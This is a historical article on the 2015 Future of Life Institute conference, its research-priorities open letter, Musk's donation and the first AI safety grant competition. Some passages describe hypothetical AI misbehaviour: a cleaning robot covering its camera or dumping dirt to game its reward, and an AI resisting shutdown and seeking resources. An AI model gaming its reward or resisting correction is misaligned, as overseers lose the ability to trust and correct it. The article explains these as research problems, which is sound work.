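# The 2015 Research Priorities Open Letter and the First Future of Life Institute Grants for AI Safety

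## The Puerto Rico conference and Elon Musk's donation

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies. In January 2015, it held a conference on artificial intelligence (AI) in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The conference led to an open letter, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", which called for research on AI that reliably does what people want and benefits society. Thousands of people signed it. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, then pledged $10 million for such research. The institute held a competition for the money and in July 2015 chose 37 projects, most of them academic, to share about $7 million.

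Nate Soares, who directed MIRI, one of the few groups already working on AI safety, predicted in *An Astounding Year* (July 2015) that some people would come to see the conference as the birthplace of a field. The post went up the day before a fundraiser, so his prediction should be discounted somewhat. Judging it requires knowing who worked on AI safety before 2015 and what the letter and the money added.

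### Some terms

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm, as opposed to making them more capable. For example, it includes a technique that lets a medical-imaging program identify the scans it is likely to get wrong, but not one that only makes the program faster.

AI alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make a system pursue what its designers or users want. This is difficult because people can rarely state in full what they want. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever its camera detects no dirt can earn the reward by covering the camera.

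Grants fund most academic research in computer science. A funder issues a request for proposals, a public call for applications with rules on topics, budgets and selection. Researchers submit a plan and a budget, and other specialists score the plans. The winners' universities receive the money and keep a share, called overhead, for buildings and administration. The rest pays largely for doctoral students and junior researchers, usually for a few years. The professor then has to apply for another grant. A subject without a regular funder therefore has trouble keeping researchers, even if professors think it is important.

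Field-building is spending meant to increase the number, standing and funding of researchers on a subject, beyond the results of any one project. A grant's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual. If a professor would have written the same paper with government money, the grant added very little research, however good the paper.

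Open Philanthropy (then called the Open Philanthropy Project, now Coefficient Giving) added its own money to Musk's. Its staff thought it fairly likely that some of the winning projects would have found support elsewhere, but they contributed because they valued the indirect benefits to the field.

### AI safety before 2015

In 2014 two small institutes did nearly all the work called AI safety. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied broad questions of strategy and did a little technical work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked on the mathematics of how a very capable future AI should reason. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a survey of budgets, put their combined spending that year at $1.75 million, split about evenly.

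That total covers only organizations that explicitly set out to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) from machines much more intelligent than people. It leaves out computer scientists who worked for other reasons on related problems, such as proving mathematically that a piece of software meets its specification. Budgets for that kind of work are hard to find, and there is little agreement on which of it is relevant.

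According to Soares, fewer than five people worked full-time on alignment in mid-2014. This is consistent with the budget figure, since about half of the $1.75 million went to the Oxford institute, where most of the work was on strategy. A third group, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University, already existed, but according to MIRI it could begin hiring only after it won several large grants around 2015.

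A few senior AI professors had already thought about the subject, and some had discussed it on the record. Some years earlier, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, had convened a presidential panel on long-term AI futures under Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University. Slides from AI100, Stanford University's hundred-year study of AI, show that one of the panel's three subgroups dealt with the longer-term pace of progress and concerns about control. According to Open Philanthropy, its staff interviewed the computer scientists Tom Mitchell and Stuart Russell in February 2014 while looking into risks from AI.

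Nobody had yet offered them a grant competition. Open Philanthropy described the 2015 competition as "the first formal RFP in this field" (request for proposals) and the first set of grants explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. In the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at the University of Padova, similarly welcomed the program for filling a gap in international research funding. Rossi was not a disinterested source, since she had just won one of the grants and sat on the institute's advisory board, but a rival competition would be easy to point to if one had existed.

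### The Future of Life Institute

None of the Future of Life Institute's five founders held a post in AI research, according to the short biographies in its list of conference participants, *The Future of AI* (2015). Max Tegmark, the president, was a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Anthony Aguirre was a cosmologist. Meia Chita-Tegmark studied developmental psychology at Boston University, and Viktoriya Krakovna was a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, had also co-founded the Cambridge centre and gave money to the institutes at Oxford and Berkeley. The institute relied on its scientific advisory board for standing among AI researchers. The board included Rossi and Russell. Russell was a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook.

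Almost everyone at the Future of Life Institute worked for free in 2015. Its annual report for that year, *Making a Difference*, describes an unpaid board and a group of volunteers. One volunteer, Richard Mallah, attended nearly a dozen AI conferences and workshops while holding a full-time job at a software company. The arrangement kept costs low, and the institute reported that 89 percent of the $2.9 million it spent that year went to AI research grants. Open Philanthropy liked the low costs but considered an all-volunteer model somewhat risky for an organization about to run a multimillion-dollar grant competition. The institute has since hired more than 35 full-time staff, according to the description of the institute that now accompanies its *AI conference* (2015).

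### Three days in San Juan

The conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", opened with a reception on the evening of Friday, 2 January 2015 and ended at lunch on Monday, 5 January. It had 79 participants, and Tallinn paid for it. According to the annual report, all conference spending in 2015 came to 5 percent of the budget, or roughly $145,000, most of which went on this meeting.

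An eleven-member scientific committee organized the program. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), it included Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. Other members included Peter Norvig, Google's director of research; Horvitz and Selman, from the earlier AAAI panel; and Russell, Rossi and Tegmark. Nobody on the committee came from MIRI or the Oxford institute.

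Those two institutes did send people, including Bostrom, Soares and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky. The academics included Mitchell, Thomas Dietterich (then president of the AAAI) and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward). Google sent its general counsel, Kent Walker, and the research scientist Ilya Sutskever. At least fourteen of the 37 people who later won grants are on the participant list, so the money may have reached fewer newcomers than the number of grants suggests.

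The program had four themes, only one of which was the danger that the small institutes had focused on. Saturday afternoon covered how to gain the economic benefits of AI while limiting the harm to workers. On Sunday morning Hassabis, Mitchell and Dileep George of the AI company Vicarious discussed whether and when anyone would build human-level AI. The organizers asked speakers to hold questions about machines' goals until four o'clock, when a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" began. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI improves its own design, becomes better at improving it, and soon far surpasses human abilities. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke, and the questions for discussion included whether people could contain such a system and whether a "friendly" one was feasible. Monday morning covered law and ethics, including autonomous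 weapons and liability for self-driving cars. The program also set aside more than two hours after lunch on Saturday and Sunday for free time and small-group discussions on the beach.

The organizers did not admit journalists and applied the Chatham House Rule, which they interpreted to mean that nobody could share a participant's talk or remarks without that person's permission. Most speakers later posted their slides. The only records of the discussions are accounts that participants wrote afterwards, and most of those who wrote at length belonged to organizations that stood to gain from the meeting's success.

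Soares wrote for MIRI that he got off the plane expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk. Instead he found a "rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead" and a shared wish to work on them. Tegmark had aimed for something like this. SuperSummary's study guide to his book *Life 3.0* (2017) quotes the goal as moving the conversation "from worrying to working", away from arguments over how worried to be and toward projects that researchers could start at once.

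The conference produced a research priorities paper (CSER, 2015), and the open letter endorsed it. A participant confirmed on the Future of Humanity Institute's website (2015) that the letter circulated at the conference. Essentially everyone there had signed it by the end, according to *2015*, the Future of Life Institute's review of its year (Conn, 2015).

It is unclear how many minds the conference changed. Conn wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand, which is probably true of the profession but less true of the attendees. Legg had written a doctoral thesis on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, Horvitz and Selman had led a panel on the subject, and the organizers had invited everyone present. The consensus that Soares described also committed researchers to little. They could agree that challenges lay ahead while thinking superintelligence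 was a century away, or while caring mainly about jobs and self-driving cars. That breadth made a common letter possible, but it also makes the signatures weak evidence of what each signatory feared.

### Musk's $10 million

Musk was already concerned about advanced AI before the conference. His biography in the participants' list mentions his warnings about it, and he was already an adviser to CSER. In January 2015, he funded AI safety research on an unprecedented scale.

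The sources differ slightly on when Musk committed to the donation. Conn writes that he announced it at the end of the conference, and according to SuperSummary's guide, Tegmark describes the announcement as the meeting's climax. The public announcement is dated 15 January, ten days after the participants left. Musk most likely told the participants first and the press later.

*Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reproduced the text of that announcement. Musk would give $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for a global research program aimed at keeping AI beneficial to humanity. He cited the letter as his reason, saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and adding that he agreed with them. According to CSER's notice on the same day, researchers anywhere in the world could apply, most of the money would go to technical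 work on AI, and the rest would go to related research in fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

Soares also said that Musk made the gift because he was impressed by how quickly researchers had turned toward alignment. That is plausible, though Musk already advised an institute on existential risk and might well have given something without the letter. The letter may have had more influence on the form of the gift. Musk could have given the money directly to MIRI or Oxford, but he funded an open competition, which needed applicants, and the list of signatories was good evidence that professors would apply.

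Musk's $10 million donation was small by the standards of almost any other field, but it was nearly six times what the two main AI safety institutes had together spent in 2014. The Future of Life Institute set aside about $6 million of it for the first round of grants. Open Philanthropy reported that Musk's terms spread this money evenly over three years, or about $2 million a year, which was still more than the two institutes' combined spending in 2014.

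### The money for OpenAI

In December 2015, eleven months after the conference, Musk co-founded OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory and later the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT. He went on to give it considerably more than he had given the Future of Life Institute. He sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit mission, and the amount of his support became part of the record at the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report from the courtroom, put the total at about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017. Musk testified that he gave the money as quarterly donations and rent for office space, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

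A year before the trial, Fortune (2025) had put the figure at around $45 million. The lower number is more credible, since Musk gave it under oath and had no obvious reason to understate it. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted that finding on 18 May. The verdict therefore did not depend on the amount.

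Musk gave OpenAI $38 million over about eighteen months, an average of a little over $2 million a month. That monthly average was about as much as his terms allowed the institute's first round of grants to pay out in a year. The grants paid for AI safety research, while OpenAI set out to build advanced AI, with safety as part of its reason for doing so. Both the $38 million and his $10 million donation to the institute are relevant to judging his priorities in 2015.

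The evidence linking the San Juan conference to OpenAI's founding is poor. The court's pretrial order, available through FindLaw, lists as undisputed that Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever founded the laboratory. Musk and Sutskever attended the conference, but Altman and Brockman are not on the list of participants. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reported that Musk traced OpenAI in his testimony to a 2015 quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for favoring humans over digital life. Roytburg's account of the testimony does not mention Puerto Rico.

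The only attributed statement connecting a conference with OpenAI comes from Yudkowsky, who was in San Juan and thinks OpenAI was a disastrous idea. Quotewise, a collection of quotations, records him recalling a conference about the looming risk of AI disaster and saying that "what came out of that conference was OpenAI". He did not name the conference, but he placed his reaction in 2015 and probably meant this one. He was not among OpenAI's founders, and none of the four is on record as saying the same.

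## What the open letter and its priorities document asked for

The open letter that Musk gave as his reason for donating $10 million was short. Its signatories asked for research and did not call for a slowdown or propose any law. A longer paper attached to the letter, the priorities document, set out two sets of research questions, one for the near future and one about machines more capable than people.

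### The letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) has four paragraphs, and the first two describe progress in AI. Researchers had spent about 20 years on "intelligent agents", systems that perceive their surroundings and act in them, and had succeeded at tasks such as recognizing speech, translating text and driving cars. Once such a technology earns money, even a small improvement is worth a lot, which attracts more investment in research. The signatories expected AI's effect on society to grow and thought the end of disease and poverty was "not unfathomable".

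In its third paragraph, the open letter recommended "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial", and explained that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". AI researchers had so far worked mostly on techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose", meaning equally useful for good and bad goals. The new research would need economists, lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists. The final paragraph adds only that researchers could start on concrete problems at once.

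The letter's only term for harm is "potential pitfalls", with no examples. It does not mention extinction or superintelligence. It sets no budget or deadline and is not addressed to any government or company. It also does not define "we", which matters when a company, its customers and the public want different things from the same system. In its *AI FAQ* (2015), the institute explained that the letter covered both narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and general AI, which could do most of what people can, but the letter itself does not specify this.

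Tegmark later conceded in the institute's *2017 Making a Difference Annual Report* that the letter "merely spoke in vague terms" about keeping AI beneficial. This is a fair description of the four-paragraph letter, but the attached paper was more specific.

### Questions for economists and lawyers

The priorities document, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), has the same title as the letter and runs to about eight pages before the references. Daniel Dewey was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, and the Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015) called him one of the principal authors. The acknowledgments name seventeen other people who commented on the document, including Hassabis, Horvitz and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. The Future of Life Institute's list of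 *AI Activities* (2015) described the document as a summary of the research areas that the grants program covered.

The first questions are economic. Russell and colleagues wanted forecasts of which jobs AI would automate, in what order, and how wages would change. AI might make humanity much richer overall while a few people received most of the gains. They asked which policies would help, and mentioned apprenticeships, changes to taxes and the minimum wage, and a basic income. They also wanted to know why some groups who do not need to work flourish and others do not, with examples ranging from ancient aristocrats to many citizens of Qatar today. They suspected that gross domestic product per person would be a poor measure of an economy that relied heavily on AI.

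The legal questions begin with self-driving cars. About 40,000 people a year died on American roads. If self-driving cars halved that number, manufacturers could still face 20,000 lawsuits, because the families of the dead can sue and nobody can identify the people the cars saved. Russell and colleagues asked what legal framework would let society have the safety benefit anyway. They also asked how a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain, expensive property damage, and how AI's ability to interpret camera footage, phone calls and emails should interact with the right to privacy.

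They also asked whether autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law, whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to ban them, and whether anyone could enforce a ban. They asked whether the weapons would make countries more willing to fight, or start battles by accident. In a revised version of the document, published in the Winter 2015 issue of the AAAI's journal, AI Magazine, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) added the question of whether oppressors and terrorists would come to prefer these weapons.

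The priorities document comes closest to regulation where it mentions law professor Ryan Calo's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission and lists criteria for judging policies, such as whether governments could verify compliance and whether a rule would stifle useful technology. It endorses no policy and treats regulation as one more subject for research.

### Verification, validity, security and control

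Russell and colleagues grouped the ways an AI system can fail under four headings for computer scientists, and a self-driving car can illustrate all four.

Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties, or in the authors' words, "Did I build the system right?" The proof takes the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behavior satisfies requirements ψ". Suppose a car travels at 20 meters per second, its computer needs half a second to react, and its brakes slow it by 8 meters per second every second. It covers 10 meters before braking and another 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 meters while braking, for a total of 35 meters. If its sensors detect every stationary obstacle at 50 meters, an engineer can prove that it will never hit one. Here φ is the assumption about the sensors and brakes, and ψ is the requirement that the car stop in time.

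The document cites seL4, the core of an operating system, as an example of ordinary software that researchers had already checked mathematically against its specification. AI is harder to verify for two reasons. An AI system such as a self-driving car must operate in a world its designer knows only partly, whereas an operating system runs on a known machine. An AI system may also learn its behavior from data. Learning theory does provide guarantees that the error rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Most of them assume that the training examples and the later cases come independently from the same source, and even then a useful guarantee can require an impractical number of examples.

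Validity is the question "Did I build the right system?" A system can meet its formal requirements and still do something unwanted. One cause is a false assumption. On ice, the same car might slow by only 2 meters per second every second and need 110 meters to stop, so the proof, though still correct, would no longer apply. Another cause is a badly chosen requirement. If the only requirement is to avoid hitting obstacles, a car that never leaves the garage meets it. The document's own example, from Russell and Norvig's textbook, is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, when the requirement should have been a clean floor. The robot repeatedly empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt.

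No proof can rule out this second kind of error, because proving that a specification leads to good results would require a separate formal definition of "good", and none exists. This makes validity the most important of the four headings for AI alignment, since a system can work exactly as designed and still produce bad results.

Security means preventing unauthorized people from manipulating the system. If a thief rewrites the car's braking software, a proof about the original software no longer applies. Russell and colleagues expected attackers to use AI as well as target it, and suggested that machine learning could help defenders detect intruders and analyze malicious programs. Most of the document's examples are ordinary software flaws, such as the Heartbleed bug of 2014. The document does not discuss inputs designed to fool a learning system, such as a road sign altered so that the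 car's camera misreads it.

Control is about what people can do once the system is running, or, as the document puts it, "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" The document identifies the handover from an automated car to its driver as a promising area for research. If the driver needs ten seconds to put down a book and understand the traffic, a car moving at 72 km/h travels another 200 meters in that time. The same problem arises with weapons, where the document distinguishes a human "in the loop" from one "on the loop". Usually, the first must approve each action, while the second watches and can intervene.

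Little of this was new in 2015. Verification and computer security were established fields, and the document cites HACMS and SAFE, two programs in these fields run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. The overlap with existing fields made it easier to recruit academics, because a professor of software verification could take up AI safety without changing fields. It also made it harder to judge how much of the funded work would have happened without a grant.

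### The same questions about more capable machines

The second half of the document deals with smarter-than-human AI, meaning systems that might "surpass human performance in most cognitive tasks". This half takes up roughly three of the eight pages.

Russell and colleagues first had to justify research on machines that did not exist. They argued that few researchers would confidently call the chance of building them negligible, given how such predictions have turned out. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", and in 1956 Britain's Astronomer Royal dismissed interplanetary travel as "utter bilge". They also argued that the probability did not need to be high to justify the work, just as people insure their homes against fire although most homes never burn down.

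The argument justifies a small budget, which is all the authors used it for, but it has gaps. Both historical examples are of skeptics who were wrong, but optimists about AI have been wrong too, and the institute acknowledged in the FAQ that progress in earlier decades had been slower than some experts predicted. The comparison with insurance is also too generous, because a homeowner knows the policy will pay out after a fire, whereas nobody knew whether research done decades in advance would apply to the machines people eventually built. The institute answered that researchers should begin partly to find out how much early progress was possible.

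The document then goes through the four headings again. Under verification, the new difficulty is a system that rewrites itself, perhaps many times, and needs to establish that its next version is safe. Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. A machine that relies on proofs in its own logic therefore cannot straightforwardly show that a successor using the same logic will reason correctly. The document leaves open whether this obstacle can be overcome.

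Validity becomes a question of how to describe human values. Russell and colleagues asked readers to imagine writing a mathematical function that captured an entire body of law. Nobody could write such a function, and it would be unsatisfactory anyway, because lawmakers expect people to apply the law flexibly. Training by reward would not solve this, since a capable enough system might take control of the reward signal, much as the cleaning robot covers its camera. Russell and colleagues therefore recommended research on machines that learn what people value, for example by inferring it from how people behave.

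Under security, the authors considered that the threat might come from the AI system itself. They suggested that if researchers could not solve validity and control, they might build "containers" that keep a system from affecting the outside world. They recommended research on containment but acknowledged that containing an arbitrary system might prove prohibitively difficult.

One of the four problems is control. An AI system that always chooses the actions that best complete its task has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot complete the task once it is off. This is true even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. More resources and more freedom of action would also be useful to it, whatever its task is. Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it does not resist being corrected or shut down, and Russell and colleagues thought that both theoretical and practical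 work on corrigibility was feasible.

The priorities document discusses superintelligence and an intelligence explosion by name only at the end of this part, and largely by quoting others. It quotes the earlier AAAI panel, which reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research on unexpected behavior in complex systems, and Stanford's AI100 study, which listed loss of control as a topic. Quoting two mainstream bodies, one of them openly doubtful, made the subject easier for professors to accept.

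Much of the priorities document's content came from the small institutes. Its references include Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and six technical reports from 2014 by Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, so the document that thousands of people later endorsed included MIRI's research agenda.

### Who signed, and when

CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatures on 11 January, the day the letter was released. On 14 January, the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) reported hundreds. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* gives more than 4,000 by 18 January, three days after Musk's gift was announced. The total was nearly 7,000 when AI Magazine printed the letter in its Winter 2015 issue. The letter's current web page has "over 8,000"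 in the text and 11,251 on the counter at the top, presumably because nobody updated the text.

These totals include people outside AI research. According to the editor's note in AI Magazine, the signatories described themselves as computer scientists and engineers but also as artists, filmmakers, students and health-care professionals. Early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of the neural-network methods behind most of the recent progress in AI, as well as the president of the AAAI and at least three former presidents. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford and Moshe Vardi of Rice University also signed.

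The signatories from companies included all three founders of DeepMind, Norvig and Sutskever of Google, Horvitz of Microsoft, Guruduth Banavar of IBM, and LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. Jen-Hsun Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is also on the web page's list of prominent signatories. Two students who later won grants, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and Owain Evans of MIT, appear further down the early list.

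The letter now appears online under the date 28 October 2015, which is more than nine months too late. The institute's announcement, Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, is from 11 January, and the institute's list of activities gives the same day. That list is itself on a page dated 12 October 2015, although it includes events from as late as 2019. Conn (2015), in *FLI November Newsletter*, announced a new news site with an improved layout. Most likely the institute rebuilt its website that autumn, and older pages took the date of the move. The page for the institute's letter on autonomous weapons (2015) is also dated too late, in February 2016, but a note on it gives the release date as 28 July 2015.

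### Headlines and objections

Press coverage was more dramatic than the letter itself. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), on the technology site CNET, began with a "sociopathic supercomputer" that might enslave mankind, though it said such a machine was decades away. The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, described a promise the signatories had not made. The article itself was mostly accurate, but it ended with a month-old warning from Stephen Hawking that AI could "spell the end of the human race". A few outlets were more careful. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* said that the signatories did not want a ban on AI research.

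Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused reporters of lying about the letter, a "pretty bloodless" text. Selman told the magazine that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria and draw attention to nearer-term problems, such as a mortgage lender's software violating an applicant's privacy. He said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us". Krakovna was alarmed that reporters had written almost entirely about superintelligence.

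Within days, Musk's donation weakened this defense. In a video announcing the gift, Musk talked about scenarios in which human civilization never recovers. Popular Science added an update admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. By October, the institute's FAQ described research on superintelligence as "an important part of the open letter", although the word "superintelligence" does not appear in the letter. Selman and the institute evidently described the same text to suit different concerns. The reporters had exaggerated what the letter said, but they were right that its organizers worried about catastrophe.

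Some critics called the research agenda "anti-AI". Russell and colleagues rejected the label in the AI Magazine version and wrote that AI researchers have a duty to ensure the technology's effects are beneficial. Other critics feared that talk of superintelligence would draw attention away from surveillance, weapons and jobs. The institute replied that both the near and the long term mattered. The priorities document supports that reply, since more than half of it deals with problems that existed or were close in 2015.

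A more substantial objection was that human-level AI was too far away to study usefully. Selman argued that people new to the field underestimated complexity. A program that is possible in principle may still be impractical, because each increase in the size of a problem can multiply the work needed to solve it. He doubted that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians, and thought superintelligence was a topic for "a few people". AI systems have since become very good at both programming and mathematics.

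The institute answered in the FAQ that most AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference put the odds of human-level AI this century above 50 percent. Those researchers were invited guests, so their views were weak evidence about the whole profession. The institute also argued, without relying on a predicted date, that making a superintelligent system safe might take decades of research, so waiting until one was near would be too late.

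Signing the 2015 letter revealed little about a person's position in this dispute. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, signed it, as did Daniel Weld. In 1994 the two had written that society would reject autonomous agents without credible means of making them safe. Etzioni later argued that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat, and cited a survey of AI researchers against Bostrom. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that *Superintelligence* owed its influence to its explanation of the danger, not to its survey data.

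In 2015, fewer people complained that the letter was too mild. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the document's questions, even though it wanted a ban on autonomous weapons and the document only asked whether a ban was workable. It complained instead that few journalists had taken the questions seriously. Stronger demands soon followed in separate letters. In June 2015 a group of economists published one with specific policy proposals, and in July more than 1,000 researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015) described the July letter as a more forceful statement of concerns from January. Because the demands were separate, people could support the research without also supporting a treaty.

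### Later open letters

The institute asked for much more in its later letters. In January 2017 it held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, where participants agreed on 23 principles for AI. According to the 2017 annual report, the principles explicitly mention superintelligence, existential risk and recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly improves itself), and over 1,200 AI researchers signed them. Tegmark thought they had "real teeth" compared with the 2015 letter, but they did not require anyone to stop building AI.

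In March 2023, the institute did ask for a six-month pause in the development of more powerful AI, as Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The wording is very different from that of the 2015 letter. According to a passage reproduced in *FLI open letter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, society has paused other technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects" and can do so again.

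In October 2025 the institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch, including Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The institute's website now shows 134,015 signatories, about twelve times as many as for the 2015 letter.

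The 2015 signatories wanted safety research to proceed alongside the development of AI, whereas the 2025 statement would make developers of superintelligence wait for the research to succeed. Some people signed both. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton, Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak among the first to sign the statement. Bengio and Wozniak had also signed the call for a pause.

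## How the 37 grants were chosen

The Future of Life Institute released its request for proposals on 22 January 2015, a week after it announced Musk's gift. Researchers had until 1 March to send a short initial proposal, and those the institute invited to continue had until 17 May to send a full one. A review panel met in late June, and the institute announced 37 winners on 1 July. The institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) scheduled the first payments for 1 September, less than eight months after the open letter.

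### A procedure from physics

The institute could move quickly because two of its founders had run grant competitions before. In 2005 Tegmark launched the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), which funds research on basic questions in physics and cosmology, and he led it with Aguirre. According to Physics Today's *Foundational Questions Institute* (2005), FQXi's first money came from the John Templeton Foundation, a charity known for promoting reconciliation between science and religion. In a 2006 guest post on the physics blog Cosmic Variance, Aguirre explained that government agencies tended to avoid speculative or "too philosophical" research, and that FQXi would fund it instead.

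The AI competition closely followed the format of FQXi's 2013 physics competition. Mladiinfo's copy of the physics call, *Call for Proposals, Physics of Information*, has the same two rounds, 300-to-500-word summary and 15-page limit for full proposals, and nearly the same list of criteria.

Reusing a tested procedure saved time, but physics and computer science have different costs. Many of FQXi's winners were theorists, and its list of awards, *Zenith Grants*, shows that most of the 2013 grants were around $100,000 or less. That sum is more useful to a theorist who needs time to think than to a computer scientist who needs to employ students and programmers.

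### Who could apply

In *An International Request for Proposals*, the Future of Life Institute said that it welcomed applications from any country and did not require project leaders to have academic credentials. By the second round, applicants needed a nonprofit institution to receive the money, and the institute offered to help them find one. Two of the eventual winners, Long Ouyang and Kaj Sotala, applied through Theiss Research, a nonprofit that administers grants for scientists.

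Applicants also did not need earlier publications on the subject. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) explained that the institute wanted to encourage researchers to enter areas where they had lacked opportunities before. This rule was sensible for building the field, because so few people had published on AI safety that requiring a record would have favored the small institutes in Oxford and Berkeley.

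The competition had two categories. Project grants, of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, would pay a small team for up to three years. Center grants, of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million, would fund a new research center on AI policy and forecasting. The institute set no formal maximum but warned that an inflated budget could price a proposal "out of the market".

### More robust, not more capable

The Future of Life Institute required every proposal to be about making AI more robust or beneficial, and excluded research on "the standard goal of making AI more capable". Any project that met this test was eligible, even if its subject did not appear in the priorities document. The institute gave priority to research that would still be useful if AI became far more capable than it was at the time. Applicants could study such systems directly or work on a present-day problem whose solution was likely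 to be a first step.

The institute was franker in the call than in the open letter eleven days earlier. It raised the possibility of AI replacing humans "perhaps altogether" and warned that creating human-level or superhuman AI might be the last big event in human history.

The distinction between robust and capable is hard to apply because the same work can improve both. Software that helps a self-driving car recognize ice and slow down makes the car safer, but it also lets the car drive in winter. Stefano Ermon of Stanford University won $250,000 for a proposal with both aims. According to the Future of Life Institute, Ermon planned methods for reasoning under uncertainty that would guarantee a certain accuracy and also work on large problems. The guarantee fits the rule, while handling larger problems is an ordinary aim of AI research. Applying the rule strictly would have excluded much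 of the work that computer scientists could offer, so reviewers presumably asked what a project was mainly for.

The institute also wanted to avoid paying for research that someone else would have funded. It wrote that a good candidate for one of its grants would "generally not be a good candidate" for NSF, DARPA or corporate research funding, "and vice versa". The NSF, or National Science Foundation, is the American government agency that funds much of the country's academic computer science. The physics call has nearly the same sentence about good candidates, with the Department of Energy in place of DARPA.

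This rule was fairly easy to follow in physics, because few agencies would pay for work on the ultimate nature of reality. It was harder to follow in AI, because DARPA already funded some of the work on verification and security that the priorities document cited.

Some professors might also relabel work they were already doing. The Future of Life Institute called this "fishing for money" and said it would reject such proposals and refuse to renew any it had funded by mistake. Full proposals had to list all the applicants' current and pending grants, which gave reviewers a weak check. A researcher could list an old grant truthfully and still describe the same project in new terms. Open Philanthropy later became more concerned that some researchers had relabeled existing work.

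### Impact per dollar

Reviewers rated eligible proposals by their expected positive impact per dollar. The criteria included scientific merit, feasibility, the team's qualifications, the chance of opening new lines of research and how much the grant would help someone's career. One criterion was the probability of success multiplied by the importance of success, so a risky project could win a grant if its success would be important enough.

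Dividing expected value by cost can reverse the ranking of two proposals. Suppose one project costs $250,000 and has a 10 percent chance of a result worth 20 points. Another costs $100,000 and has an 80 percent chance of a result worth 2 points. The riskier project has the higher expected value, 2 points (0.1 × 20) against 1.6 (0.8 × 2). Per $100,000, however, its expected value is only 0.8 points, compared with 1.6 for the safer project. Nobody could measure the value of AI safety research this precisely, but the principle favored cheap proposals from the start.

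### Overhead and the route of the money

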